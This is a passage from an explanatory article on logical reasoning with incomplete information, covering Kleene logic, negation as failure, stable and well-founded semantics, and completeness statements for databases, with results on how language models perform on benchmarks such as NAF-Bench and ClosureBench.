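| Strong Kleene tables | Unknown | Unknown |
| SQL, with Anne's status null | No rows | No rows |
| Certain answers | Yes | Unknown |

The closed-world assumption gets the first answer right for a bad reason. It treats Anne as unmarried because no fact establishes that she is married, so its choice of Jack is a guess. SQL's result is the most misleading, because a reader could easily take "no rows" to mean "no" when the true answer is "yes".

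People find the puzzle hard too. In a 2002 study of reasoning by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, most participants said the answer could not be determined. They presumably stopped when they noticed that Anne's marital status was missing, without trying both possibilities. A language model may have seen the puzzle and its solution in training, so a correct answer to the original wording is weak evidence that it can reason through both possibilities.

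A disguised version would be a better test, such as one set in a hospital. Suppose the patients in beds 1, 2 and 3 have been tested for a contagious infection. The results are positive for bed 1, negative for bed 3 and missing for bed 2. If a nurse asks whether an infected patient is next to an uninfected one, the answer is "yes". Staff can start preparing to separate them, but won't know which two patients to separate until the missing result arrives.

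A model that abstains on a part therefore doesn't have to abstain on the whole. It should answer "unknown" about bed 2, "yes" about the row of beds, and "unknown" about which pair is at risk. It can find the "yes" by trying every combination of true and false for the unknown atoms and checking whether the answer changes. Each extra unknown atom doubles the number of combinations, so this is practical for a few but not for hundreds.

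Splitting into cases also works only if one of the cases must hold, which depends on why a result is missing. If the result for bed 2 is missing because the bed is empty, no infected patient is next to an uninfected one and the answer is "no".

### Three-valued logic with language models

Developers can use three-valued logic to decide when a system should ask for more information. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about government policies, such as whether a sale is exempt from tax. A language model turns the policy into yes-or-no questions and writes a formula that combines them. A smaller model then checks each question against what the user has said and marks it true, false or "maybe". Ordinary code evaluates the formula with Kleene's strong tables. If the result is "maybe",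 the code sets aside the parts already settled and asks the user about one of the remaining unknowns.

Because it uses the tables, such a system will sometimes ask an unnecessary question, as it would about Anne. The extra question takes a moment of the user's time but doesn't produce a wrong answer.

The researchers tested the system on ShARC, a benchmark in which the correct response may be "yes", "no", "irrelevant" or a follow-up question. The system chose the correct type of response 79.0% of the time on the development set and 70.2% on the test set. The best competing system scored 80.5% on the development set, and the best on the test set scored 77.9%. The competing systems were trained on thousands of examples, whereas the language model that wrote the formulas was given only 20.

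Most of the difficulty was in translating text into logic. When Erwin and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the right questions, it combined them into a correct formula about 92% of the time, but it succeeded less than half the time when it also had to extract the questions from the policy.

The benchmark also caused some of the errors. Erwin and colleagues inspected 160 of them and judged that in 36% the system's response could count as correct. For example, one policy exempted items sold to charity, and the reference answers often assumed such a sale when the user had never mentioned one. Whenever the system instead asked "Are you selling the item to an eligible charity?", the benchmark marked it wrong. Erwin and colleagues connect such cases with the closed-world assumption, but under that assumption the unmentioned sale would be false, and these reference answers treated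 it as true.

In that system, "maybe" means that the user hasn't supplied a fact. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, instead use a language model's own judgments as truth values, extending work they published in 2025. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. There are four possible results:

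| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | Conflict | True |
| **Cannot verify** | False | Gap |

A logical reasoner then combines these pairs. It counts an "and" statement as verified if the model can verify both parts, and as refuted if the model can refute either one. As in the strong Kleene tables, the whole statement can be refuted even if the model can neither verify nor refute one of its parts. Allen and colleagues also allow a third value, taken from weak Kleene logic, for replies that don't contain one of the expected phrases, but it never occurred in their tests.

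They tested the double question on 800 question-and-answer pairs from two factual benchmarks, using six models from 2024 and 2025. The system abstained on conflicts and gaps. Compared with asking only whether each answer was true, this raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.06. But the share of pairs that got a definite verdict fell by about 46 percentage points, which is a large loss. The comparison also favors the method, because it scores the system only on the pairs where it gave a verdict, while the baseline had to judge them all. Some of the gain may come from skipping hard questions.

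For the three larger models, conflicts were about three times as common as gaps, so most abstentions came from a model accepting both the case for a statement and the case against it. A single "unknown" value would not have distinguished conflicts from gaps. The distinction matters because a gap might be filled by looking up the fact, while a conflict suggests that the model's judgments on the subject are unreliable.

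Allen and colleagues also built a database of 228 statements about medicines, including some rules they knew were false. The reasoner derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged each one. The system found 92 conflicts between the database and the model. For example, a false rule implied that all 25 opioids were non-addictive, and the model refuted every case. Unlike classical logic, this logic confines each contradiction to the statements involved. Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoning remains sound, so each step follows from the statements before it, but the model's judgments about medicines could still be wrong.

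Neural networks can learn the tables without much difficulty. In *THEIA*, Li (2026) trained a network with only 2.75 million parameters on problems that combined arithmetic, comparisons, sets and logic, with some of the inputs marked unknown. Li did not program Kleene's rules into the network, but in five training runs from different starting points, it learned all 39 entries of the strong tables, which here included "implies" and "if and only if", with over 99% accuracy on each. A small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also learned them all.

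Li's network had an advantage that a model reading a chart lacks, because its inputs came with the unknowns already marked.

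## Explicit denial, failure to prove, and rules with no settled answer

A rule that acts on missing information has to distinguish a denial from a failure to find anything. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz illustrated this in 1991 with an example that they credited to John McCarthy. A school bus may cross a railway line if no train is coming, and a programmer could write that rule in two ways:

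```
cross if not train
cross if -train
```

With "not train", the bus may cross if the program can't prove that a train is coming, even if that's only because the driver hasn't looked. With "-train", the bus may cross only if the program can prove that no train is coming, so somebody has to check the line first.

The word "not" here is negation as failure, as in Clark's search of the flight database. The minus sign marks *explicit negation*, a stated or proved denial, also called strong or classical negation. A hospital faces the same choice when it writes a rule for giving penicillin. The rule "give it if not allergic" would permit the dose for a patient whose allergy list doesn't mention penicillin, even if somebody copied that list from an old letter. The rule "give it if -allergic" would require a recorded denial, such as the entry "no known allergies".

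### Programs with both kinds of "not"

A logic program without explicit negation answers questions about single atoms with "yes" or "no". *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information* (Gelfond, 1994) describes how explicit negation allows a third answer, "unknown". In the simplest case, the program supports exactly one set of atoms and denials, called its *answer set*. The answer to a question is "yes" if the set contains the atom, "no" if it contains the atom's denial, and "unknown" if it contains neither.

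Gelfond's example is a college that awards scholarships by four rules:

```
eligible(x)  if high_grades(x)
eligible(x)  if minority(x) and fair_grades(x)
-eligible(x) if -fair_grades(x) and -high_grades(x)
interview(x) if not eligible(x) and not -eligible(x)
```

Ann's file lists her grades as fair and not high, but doesn't include whether she belongs to a minority. The first two rules can't prove her eligible, and the third can't prove her ineligible because her grades are fair. Her eligibility is therefore unknown, so she gets an interview under the last rule. That rule needs both kinds of negation because it applies when the program can prove neither a statement nor its denial.

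A programmer can still apply the closed-world assumption to a chosen predicate by adding one rule. Baral, Gelfond and Scherl, in *Using answer set programming to answer complex queries*, do this for a list of places and the regions that contain them:

```
-in(x, y) if not in(x, y)
```

With this rule, the program concludes that Iraq is not in Europe if it can't prove that it is, while other predicates stay open. These denials are reliable only if the list is complete. If the college added the same kind of rule for "eligible", the answer about Ann would change from "unknown" to "no" and she would lose her interview, even though nobody had asked about her minority status.

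The absence of a denial can also produce a "yes". Baral and colleagues consider a short text in which John flies to Baghdad, planning to meet Bob there. Asked whether they met, their program answers "yes", because under one of its rules a planned event counts as having happened unless the program can prove that it didn't. That is a reasonable guess about two travellers, but the same rule applied to a patient's chart would count every scheduled operation as performed until somebody recorded a cancellation.

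### Rules that depend on each other in a circle

Apt and Bol point out that once rules can have "not" among their conditions, the methods for deriving denials become self-referential and may lead to paradox. The search for a proof of A may itself depend on "not A".

Suppose a clinic's rota has two rules. Eve works if Frank doesn't, and Frank works if Eve doesn't.

```
e if not f
f if not e
```

To find out whether Eve works, a computer using Clark's search has to check whether Frank works, which depends on whether Eve works, so the search never ends. The rules still allow two sensible arrangements, in which either Eve or Frank works alone. Logicians call this circular dependency an *even loop* because it passes through an even number of "nots".

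Another clinic has an annex that opens if Ben works. Ben works if Carol doesn't, Carol works if Dan doesn't, and Dan works if Ben doesn't.

```
a if b
b if not c
c if not d
d if not b
```

This is an *odd loop*, and no arrangement satisfies it. If Ben works, Dan has no reason to, so Carol works, and then Ben has no reason to work. If Ben doesn't work, Dan does, so Carol doesn't, and then Ben must work.

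### Stable models

In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed a test for whether a set of true atoms fits a program. It works as follows:

1. Guess which atoms are true, and treat all others as false.
2. Delete every rule with a condition "not x" where x is in the guess.
3. Remove the remaining "not" conditions, since the guess makes them true.
4. Apply the rules that are left until they produce nothing new.

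If the result is exactly the original guess, the guess is a *stable model*. Answer sets extend this test to programs with explicit denials. The even loop has four possible guesses, and two of them pass:

| Guess | What remains of the rules | Result | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody works | Eve works; Frank works | Both work | No |
| Eve works | Eve works | Eve works | Yes |
| Frank works | Frank works | Frank works | Yes |
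| Both work | Nothing | Nobody works | No |

The test also rejects atoms that support only each other. Clark's completed database left open whether the four cities in the flight loop had routes to Banff. A guess that includes those routes fails the test because the rules can't produce them from the facts. The only stable model has no route to Banff, which agrees with Reiter's rule. More generally, Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009) explain in *Answer Set Programming* that a program has exactly one stable model if none of its loops passes through a "not".

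A program with several stable models needs a rule for turning them into one answer. *Credulous* reasoning accepts an atom that is true in at least one stable model, and *skeptical* reasoning accepts only an atom that is true in all of them. If the question is whether Eve works, credulous reasoning gives "yes" and skeptical reasoning gives "no". But this "no" means only that she isn't working in at least one model. Telling a patient "Eve isn't working" on that basis would be over-closure. Gelfond's convention is safer because it gives "no" only if every answer set contains an explicit denial, so its answer about Eve is "unknown".

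Another of Gelfond's examples shows how a program can fail to account for missing information. A student, Mike, has grades that are "fair or high", which gives two answer sets. In one, his grades are high and he is eligible. In the other, they are fair, his eligibility is undetermined and he gets an interview. Since he gets an interview in only one set, the program answers "unknown" when asked whether to interview him. But the college wanted to interview students whose eligibility it can't determine, and Mike is one of them. The problem is that the "not" in the interview rule applies to one answer set at a time. Gelfond adds an operator K, for "known", that applies across all of them. With K in the rule, the program answers "unknown" about Mike's eligibility and "yes" about the interview.

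The odd loop has no stable models. Credulous reasoning therefore gives "no" for whether the annex is open, because no model has it open. Skeptical reasoning gives "yes", because no model has it shut. This "yes" is *vacuous*, since it holds only because there are no models to check. The same reasoning would show that Ben, Carol and Dan all work.

Eiter and colleagues note that one bad rule can cause this problem throughout a program. The shortest odd loop is "p if not p", and adding it to any program that doesn't mention p leaves that program with no stable models. With this rule in a hospital's allergy program, every patient would count as allergic to every drug under skeptical reasoning. A system that reasons skeptically should therefore check that at least one stable model exists before it answers "yes".

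Programmers also use odd loops deliberately to exclude unwanted arrangements. Suppose the first clinic has an annex that opens if Eve works, and its manager wants to rule out any arrangement that leaves it shut:

```
e if not f
f if not e
a if e
a if not a
```

Frank can't work alone, because the annex would then have no reason to open and the last rule would become a paradox. The only stable model has Eve at work and the annex open, so skeptical reasoning accepts both. If somebody then records "the annex is open" as a fact, the last rule no longer excludes anything, Frank can work alone, and "Eve works" is no longer a skeptical conclusion. Eiter and colleagues use a program of this form to show that adding one conclusion as a fact can remove another. A language model could cause the same problem by saving its conclusions in its notes without marking them as conclusions.

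### The well-founded semantics

In 1991 Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf published the *well-founded semantics*, which labels each atom true, false or *undefined*. One way to compute it alternates between broad and strict estimates of what is true. The procedure first treats no atom as true, so every "not" condition holds, and derives a broad list of every atom that might be true. It then treats every atom on that list as true, so any "not" condition on a listed atom fails, and derives a strict list. It repeats both steps, each using the latest list, until neither list changes. Atoms on the strict list are true, atoms missing from the broad list are false, and the rest are undefined.

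For the odd loop, the generous list contains all four atoms and the strict list contains none, so all four are undefined. If we add the fact that Dan is working for some other reason, then Carol doesn't work, Ben does, and the annex opens. The well-founded semantics and both kinds of stable-model reasoning then agree on this result.

Without such a fact, the answer depends on the reading of "not":

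| Reading | Odd loop: does the annex open? | Even loop: does Eve work? | Even loop: does Eve or Frank work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's search | Never finishes | Never finishes | Never finishes |
| Well-founded | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Credulous | No | Yes | Yes |
| Skeptical | Yes, vacuously | No | Yes |

The last column shows a weakness of the well-founded semantics. One of the two people works in each stable model, so somebody must be at the clinic, but the well-founded semantics combines two undefined atoms, and the result is "undefined". Kleene's tables failed on Anne's marital status for the same reason. However, the well-founded semantics is much easier to compute. For programs without variables, computation time grows only as a fixed power of the program's size, whereas deciding whether a stable model exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

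"Undefined" differs from "unknown" in what would settle the question. If a patient's penicillin allergy status is unknown, a test or a better record could settle it. The odd loop can arise even in a complete rota, so searching more records won't help, and a useful reply would tell the manager that the rules conflict. In the even loop, the rules are consistent but leave a choice, so someone has to decide between Eve and Frank. An assistant that answered "I don't know" in all these cases would be right to abstain, but it wouldn't tell the user what to do next.

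### Testing whether models follow a specified reading

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether language models can apply whichever reading the prompt specifies. For their benchmark, NAF-Bench (short for "negation as failure"), they used a generator to produce 120 programs and logic solvers to compute the correct answer under each of the four readings. They then turned the programs into sentences such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". Models had to answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or "cannot be determined". For Clark's search, "cannot be determined" was correct when the search would never finish.

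The programs came in four groups of 30. One group had no loop that affected the answer, one had odd loops, and two had even loops. In one even-loop group, the answer depended on how the loop was resolved, as with Eve. In the other it was "yes" either way, as with "Eve or Frank". The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each reading:

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Clark's search |
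|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |

The last three are smaller models that anyone can download, and they all scored below 75% on every reading. A program could have scored 75% on each reading by always giving the same answer, because three of the four groups share a correct answer. That answer is "yes" under the two stable-model readings and "cannot be determined" under the other two.

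Some of their correct answers also came from faulty reasoning. Odd-loop programs have no stable models, so the skeptical answer is a vacuous "yes", which a model can also reach by following the chain of rules without noticing the loop. Llama3-8B answered "yes" for 25 of the 30 odd-loop programs, but its explanations never mentioned the lack of stable models. Under the credulous reading, where the answer is "no", it got only 2 of the same programs right. Qwen2.5-coder got 23 right under the skeptical reading and 3 under the credulous one.

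When the well-founded answer was "undefined", Llama3-8B gave a definite "yes" or "no" 74% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 71%. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was better than its score suggests, since about 80% of its explanations for these programs concluded that the atom was undefined, but it often failed to select the matching option. OpenAI's o4-mini made subtler mistakes. In one published example, it correctly found an atom undefined but then treated it as false because nothing supported it. Over-closure comes from the same confusion of "cannot be determined" with "definitely no".

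Reordering the rules should not change any of these answers. Bao and colleagues tested 160 combinations of program and instruction, each with the rules in four different orders. The three smaller models changed their answer at least once in 54% to 67% of cases, o4-mini in 15%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 1% and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A user who saw only one answer from a smaller model could not tell whether it depended on the order.

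The perfect scores come from synthetic programs of one fixed size, so they don't show that the two strongest models could handle larger programs or a real hospital's rules. In a separate test of the smaller models, program size mattered little compared with the kind of loop. NAF-Bench also leaves out explicit negation, and in its main set the answer is "yes" whenever no loop affects it. It therefore doesn't test cases like the railway crossing, or whether a model infers "no" from a fact's absence.

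On Bao and colleagues' leaderboard, which uses a different set of 77 programs, the open model Gemma4-31B scored 100% for Clark's search, 98.7% for the well-founded semantics, 85.7% for credulous reasoning and 77.9% for skeptical reasoning. These scores suggest that their conclusion that following a specified reading remains unsolved for open models is too broad.

### What models assume when nobody specifies a reading

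Few people who ask a model about a rulebook will specify a semantics, so the model's default matters more in everyday use. Bao and colleagues gave the models the same 120 programs and asked only for commonsense reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on every program. They answered "yes" when there was no loop or when every way of resolving the loop gave "yes", and "cannot be determined" when the resolutions disagreed or there were none.

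This default matches none of the four readings, but it is arguably the best of the five for deciding when to abstain. Unlike the well-founded semantics, it supports the conclusion that Eve or Frank must be working, and unlike skeptical reasoning, it doesn't produce a vacuous "yes" from contradictory rules. Models that give the same answers may still reason differently, though. In the published examples, Claude Sonnet 5 checked both ways of resolving an even loop, while GPT-5.6 Sol, in a shorter explanation, assumed that one atom was false and followed only that case.

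The other models often abstained for no good reason. On the 30 programs without a relevant loop, where the answer is "yes" under every reading, o4-mini answered "cannot be determined" 18 times, Qwen2.5-coder 20 times and DeepSeek-R1 22 times. o4-mini was almost always correct once the prompt specified a stable-model reading or Clark's search, so stating the rule is an easy way to prevent both needless abstention and unjustified answers, at least for that model.

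### Remedies

For the smaller models, Bao and colleagues tried three remedies on a set of 44 programs under the well-founded semantics. One was to have the model translate the sentences into a logic program and let a solver apply the semantics. Another was a prompt that told the model to state each atom's value before answering. The table gives the percentage correct, counting responses without a readable answer as wrong:

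| Model | Direct answer | Each atom's value first | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59 | 82 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 45 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama3-8B | 48 | 48 | 70 |

The solver helped most because it never misapplies the semantics. The remaining errors came from translation. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, produced a usable program in only 38 of the 44 cases. A solver can't choose between readings of the rulebook, so someone still has to decide which one is intended.

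Stating the values first helped less. It raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 49% to 62% when unreadable responses were excluded, but it also produced more of those responses, which cancelled the gain when they were counted. Some of the benefit may have come from the prompt's wording, which explained how to treat loops under the well-founded semantics. The instruction not to split into cases unless the semantics required it suits this reading but would need changing for the stable-model readings.

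The remaining remedy was *fine-tuning*, or further training, on worked examples that a solver had checked. It raised Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, from 18 correct answers out of 44 to 40 when the test used the same style of wording as the training examples. When the researchers reworded the same problems as abstract propositions, the model's score fell from 30 before training to 28 after. The training seems to have taught it to handle one style of wording rather than the semantics. Bao and colleagues recommend training on several wordings, which would show whether the skill can carry over to a new one.

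## Sources that are complete for some questions only

A hospital's pharmacy system should contain every drug the hospital has dispensed to a patient, but not the painkillers she buys at a supermarket. If a doctor asks whether the hospital has given her warfarin and there is no entry for it, the answer is "no", but the open-world assumption would wrongly leave it unknown. If the doctor asks whether she has taken ibuprofen this week, a missing entry leaves the answer unknown, and the closed-world assumption would wrongly give "no".

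Large public databases have the same problem. A *knowledge base* such as Wikidata stores each fact in three parts, for example "Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Physics". In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) call the closed-world and open-world assumptions extreme stances. In 2014, Xin Luna Dong and colleagues reported that 71% of the people in Freebase, a knowledge base then run by Google, had no recorded place of birth. Under the closed-world assumption, this would mean that those people had no place of birth at all.

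The *local closed-world assumption* is a compromise between closed-world and open-world reasoning. It treats a missing statement as false only for predicates or scopes that somebody has declared complete, and as unknown for everything else. A *scope* is the set of cases that a question asks about or that a source is supposed to list in full. If the source is complete for the question's whole scope, a "no" based on a missing statement is a *licensed negative*.

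### An agent that knew which files were absent

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built this idea into a software agent that did tasks by running UNIX commands. One command, `ls -a`, lists every file in a directory. If the agent ran it in the directory `/tex` and saw only `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`, it could conclude that no other file was there.

The agent couldn't store all those denials, because there are infinitely many possible file names. Instead, it kept a second database that recorded where its information was complete. After listing `/tex`, it added this entry:

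```
LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))
```

LCW stands for "local closed world", and the entry means that the agent's database of facts includes every file f in `/tex`. In general, LCW(Φ) holds if every true atom of the form Φ is in the database of facts. To find out whether an atom was true, the agent went through three steps:

1. If the atom was in the database of facts, it returned the stored value, true or false.
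2. If the atom was missing but an LCW entry covered it, it returned "false".
3. Otherwise, it returned "unknown".

Golden and colleagues point out that the agent had run a command that returns exhaustive information, so it was not assuming a closed world. The nurse's admission interview was exhaustive in the same way.

A source can also stop being complete. Suppose the agent knows the length of every file in a directory. If it compresses one of them, it no longer knows that file's length, and if it moves in a new file, it may not know the new file's length. If it moves a file out, its information stays complete. After adding a file, the agent can make its information complete again by measuring only that file. Similarly, if the patient has a reaction at home after the nurse's interview, the allergy list is no longer complete, but a doctor can complete it by asking what has happened since,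 without repeating the whole interview.

Golden and colleagues tested the agent with and without LCW entries on two sets of tasks, mostly file searches:

| Tasks | Steps executed with LCW | Steps executed without LCW | Tasks unfinished without LCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tasks, 9 of them impossible | 55 | 724 | 8 |
| 14 tasks, all possible | 55 | 140 | 1 |

With LCW, the agent finished every task within the time limit. Without it, a typical search included 16 unnecessary directory listings, because the agent could not tell that it already had the answer. Under-closure leads to this kind of wasted searching in any program that can keep looking. The LCW entries saved the most work on the set with impossible tasks, where the agent had to recognise that what it was looking for wasn't there.

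The same researchers described efficient ways to draw and update such conclusions in *Tractable Closed World Reasoning with Updates* (1994) and in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997).

### Completeness statements

The database researcher Amihai Motro had already proposed a similar idea. Motro (1986) objected that the closed-world assumption is "always made on the database as a whole", which is often unrealistic. He suggested storing a description of the parts for which it holds, so that a system could show users whether an answer was complete. He developed the theory further in 1989.

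Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, took up the question of when a partly complete database gives a complete answer. Alon Levy's later patent, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers*, explains the method with a film database. One of its tables gives each film's title, director and year, and is complete only for films made from 1965 onwards:

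```
If (title, director, year) is true and year ≥ 1965,
then the row (title, director, year) is in the table.
```

An answer is complete if adding rows that the statement allows to be missing, here older films, could not change it. A list of films made in 1994 passes this test, but a list of the directors of films now showing in New York fails it, because a cinema might be showing a film from 1950. The second list could still be complete on a particular day if the table happens to contain every film showing. Levy treats this as a separate question, and notes that for some kinds of query no method can always decide whether the answer is complete.

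Darari, Nutt and colleagues, in *Completeness Statements about RDF Data Sources and Their Use for Query Answering*, adapted these ideas to data on the web. Their statements have the form

```
Compl(P1 | P2)
```

which means that the source contains every true fact of the form P1 for which the condition P2 holds. More exactly, they compare the available data with an ideal version that contains every relevant fact about the world. The statement is true if every fact that fits P1 and P2 in the ideal version is also in the available data. For example, this statement covers every actor in every film that Quentin Tarantino directed:

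```
Compl( (m, actor, a) | (m, type, Movie), (m, director, Tarantino) )
```

In May 2013, DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, did not include the fact that Quentin Tarantino played Mr. Brown in his own film *Reservoir Dogs*. A closed-world reading would therefore have wrongly denied that he acted in it. The film site IMDb had a note beside the film's cast list confirming that the list was complete, but the note was in ordinary English, which the query software of the time couldn't use.

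Statements can also cover a single subject, as in Darari, Razniewski and colleagues' *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (2016). One of its examples declares a source complete for the children of a man called Ted. The nurse could use the same form to declare the allergy list complete for patient 12, with no condition attached:

```
Compl( (patient 12, allergic to, d) )
```

Statements that a source is complete on narrow topics can be combined to show that it is complete on a broader one. Wikidata lists all three members of the Apollo 11 crew. Darari and colleagues explain that if it also listed all of each astronaut's children, then a list of the crew's children would be complete, even if nobody had stated so directly.

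Questions containing "not" need more care. Darari, Razniewski and Nutt (2014), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements*, consider a source that is complete for Oscar winners but not for people with tattoos:

| Question | Is every name returned certain to be right? | Could the list be missing names? |
|---|---|---|
| Who won an Oscar? | Yes | No |
| Who has a tattoo but no Oscar? | Yes | Yes |
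| Who won an Oscar but has no tattoo? | No | No |

When a question contains a "not", every name returned is provably right if the source is complete for whatever follows the "not". The source needs to be complete only for the cases that the rest of the question picks out. Suppose a pharmacist asks which patients on ward 3 are not allergic to penicillin. The allergy lists have to be complete for the patients on ward 3, but gaps in other patients' lists don't matter. If the hospital's list of who is on the ward has gaps, the answer will miss some patients, but it won't include anyone who is allergic.

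All of this reasoning assumes that the completeness statements are true. Somebody has to establish that they are, and a true statement can become false as the world changes. Darari, Razniewski and Nutt suggest adding timestamps, so a doctor could at least see that the nurse declared the list complete three years ago.

Some predicates are also too vague for a list to be complete. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count. "Allergic to" is clearer, though a complete list of a patient's allergies may leave out drugs that only made the patient feel sick.

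A count can show indirectly whether a list is complete. In Razniewski and colleagues' running example, a small knowledge base lists two of the 37 awards Marie Curie received, or about 5.4%. The count shows that the list is incomplete, but not which awards are missing. If the count matches the number of entries and the entries are correct, the list must be complete. If a referral letter mentions "three drug allergies" but names only latex and ibuprofen, a model therefore has reason not to answer "no" when asked about a penicillin allergy.

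### The partial completeness assumption

Few sources come with completeness statements, and writing one for every subject in a large knowledge base would take far too long. Researchers who work with knowledge bases often use a general rule instead, the *partial completeness assumption*. For a knowledge base K, a subject s and a predicate p, it can be written as follows:

```
If (s, p, o) is in K for at least one o,
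then every true (s, p, o′) is in K.
```

If K lists one award for Marie Curie, the rule implies that she won no others, on the assumption that an editor who entered one value probably entered them all. The rule implies nothing about whether she had pets if K lists none.

The rule is safe for a predicate that can have only one value, such as place of birth. It is less reliable for awards. Razniewski and colleagues' example lists two awards for Curie, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, so the rule would wrongly imply that she did not win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Such an error may be tolerable when a program needs many negative examples to learn general patterns and can cope with some wrong ones.

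Treating a list as complete whenever it has any entries works badly for allergies. If a patient's chart lists latex and ibuprofen, this rule gives "no" for penicillin, whether the entries came from the nurse's interview or an old letter. If the chart listed no allergies, the rule would give "unknown". A partial list can therefore lead to an unsupported "no" where an empty list would not.

*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) combines several signals to get better evidence of completeness, including whether the number of values had stayed the same over recent editions of the knowledge base and whether the subject was well known, since editors are more likely to finish a famous person's entry. A program then learned rules from cases that people had checked, such as "the awards of well-known people are usually complete". The paper reports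 F1 scores of 90% to 100% for nine of the ten predicates tested. The exception was marriage, because it is hard to predict whether someone has had a spouse whom the knowledge base doesn't list. These rules give good guesses about many subjects at once, but a doctor asking about one patient needs evidence about that patient's list.

### "No value", "unknown value" and reasons for an empty list

Wikidata editors can enter "no value" as the child of someone known to have had no children, and "unknown value" as the mother of someone whose mother nobody can identify. If nobody has entered anything, the property is missing.

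"Unknown value" means that a value exists but isn't known, which is easy to misread. If a person's entry has "unknown value" for "child", the answer to "Did she have children?" is "yes", and only "Who were they?" should be answered "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" to both would be abstaining unnecessarily on the first. If the entry doesn't mention children at all, "unknown" is right for both.

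The health-record format FHIR has codes for why a list is empty. The version that HL7 generated in October 2025 contains six. The table applies them to an empty allergy list when a doctor asks about penicillin:

| Code | Meaning | Answer | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nil Known | Somebody such as the patient has reported that there is nothing to record | No | None |
| Not Asked | Nobody has looked into it | Unknown | Ask the patient |
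| Not Started | Work on the list hasn't begun | Unknown | Ask the patient |
| Unavailable | Nobody can obtain the information, for example because the patient is unconscious | Unknown | Check other records or ask relatives |
| Information Withheld | The sender left the contents out for privacy or confidentiality | Unknown | Request access |
| Closed | The list is no longer in use or relevant | Unknown | Look for a current list |

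Only "Nil Known" justifies a "no". The other codes all lead to "unknown", but they are worth keeping apart because they call for different next steps. HL7 also warns against assuming that somebody withheld a list because of its contents, since withholding may just be a policy. The model therefore shouldn't treat a withheld list as a hint that the patient has a serious allergy.

New Zealand's version of the standard, *FHIR New Zealand Patient Summary IG*, adds a code for when the system that holds the data can't be reached. The right answer is still "unknown", but trying again later may settle the question.

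These codes can't show whether the chart that lists latex and ibuprofen is complete, because the format allows a reason only if the list is empty. *Netherlands - Generic Functions for data exchange Implementation Guide* repeats this constraint. Wikidata's "no value" has the same limitation. It can record that a country has no official language, but not that it has none besides the two already entered. For patient 12, the nurse would have to record either that the list is complete or that the patient has no penicillin allergy.

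### ClosureBench

A model given a list of a source's complete predicates still has to apply the list correctly. ClosureBench tests this step alone. It contains 320 scenarios from eight fields, including hospital access, finance and cloud computing. Each scenario appears in three prompts that differ only in the *closure rule*, the rule for interpreting missing facts. Each prompt states whether the rule is open, closed or locally closed and names any complete predicates, so the model doesn't have to judge the source's completeness itself.

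Belardinelli and colleagues determined the correct answer to each of the 960 prompts as follows:

1. Apply the scenario's rules to its facts until they produce nothing new. If the atom in question is among the results, the answer is "true".
2. If it isn't, but the scenario explicitly denies the atom, the answer is "false".
3. If neither applies, the closure rule decides between "false" and "unknown". Under the local rule, that depends on whether the atom's own predicate is on the list of complete predicates.

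In one scenario, a piece of software called Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may deploy to production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval, but the scenario doesn't mention whether Service F has approval. The model has to judge the statement "Service F may deploy to production". The rule can't derive it without the approval, and nothing denies it, so the closure rule decides:

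| Closure rule | Complete predicates | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open | None | Unknown |
| Closed | All | False |
| Local | "Has deployment approval" and "may deploy" | False |

If the local rule had left "may deploy" off the list, the correct answer would have been "unknown".

In 128 of the scenarios, the answer is the same under all three rules because a stated fact, a derived fact or an explicit denial settles the question. The other 192 test whether a model follows the closure rule. Belardinelli and colleagues count one of these scenarios as correct only if the model answers all three of its prompts correctly.

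The stricter measure is needed because a program could do fairly well overall while ignoring the closure rule. A program that always treats a missing fact as "unknown" gets all 384 prompts right in the 128 settled scenarios. In the other 192 scenarios, it gets every open-world prompt right, every closed-world prompt wrong, and half of the local prompts right. That makes 384 + 192 + 96 = 672 correct answers out of 960, or 70%. A program that always treats a missing fact as "false" also gets 70%. Both score 0% on the stricter measure, because neither answer is right for both the open-world and the closed-world prompt.

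The table gives each model's average percentage of correct answers over three runs. The last two columns cover only the local prompts in the 192 scenarios:

| Model | All prompts | All three answers right | Local rule, complete predicate | Local rule, other predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
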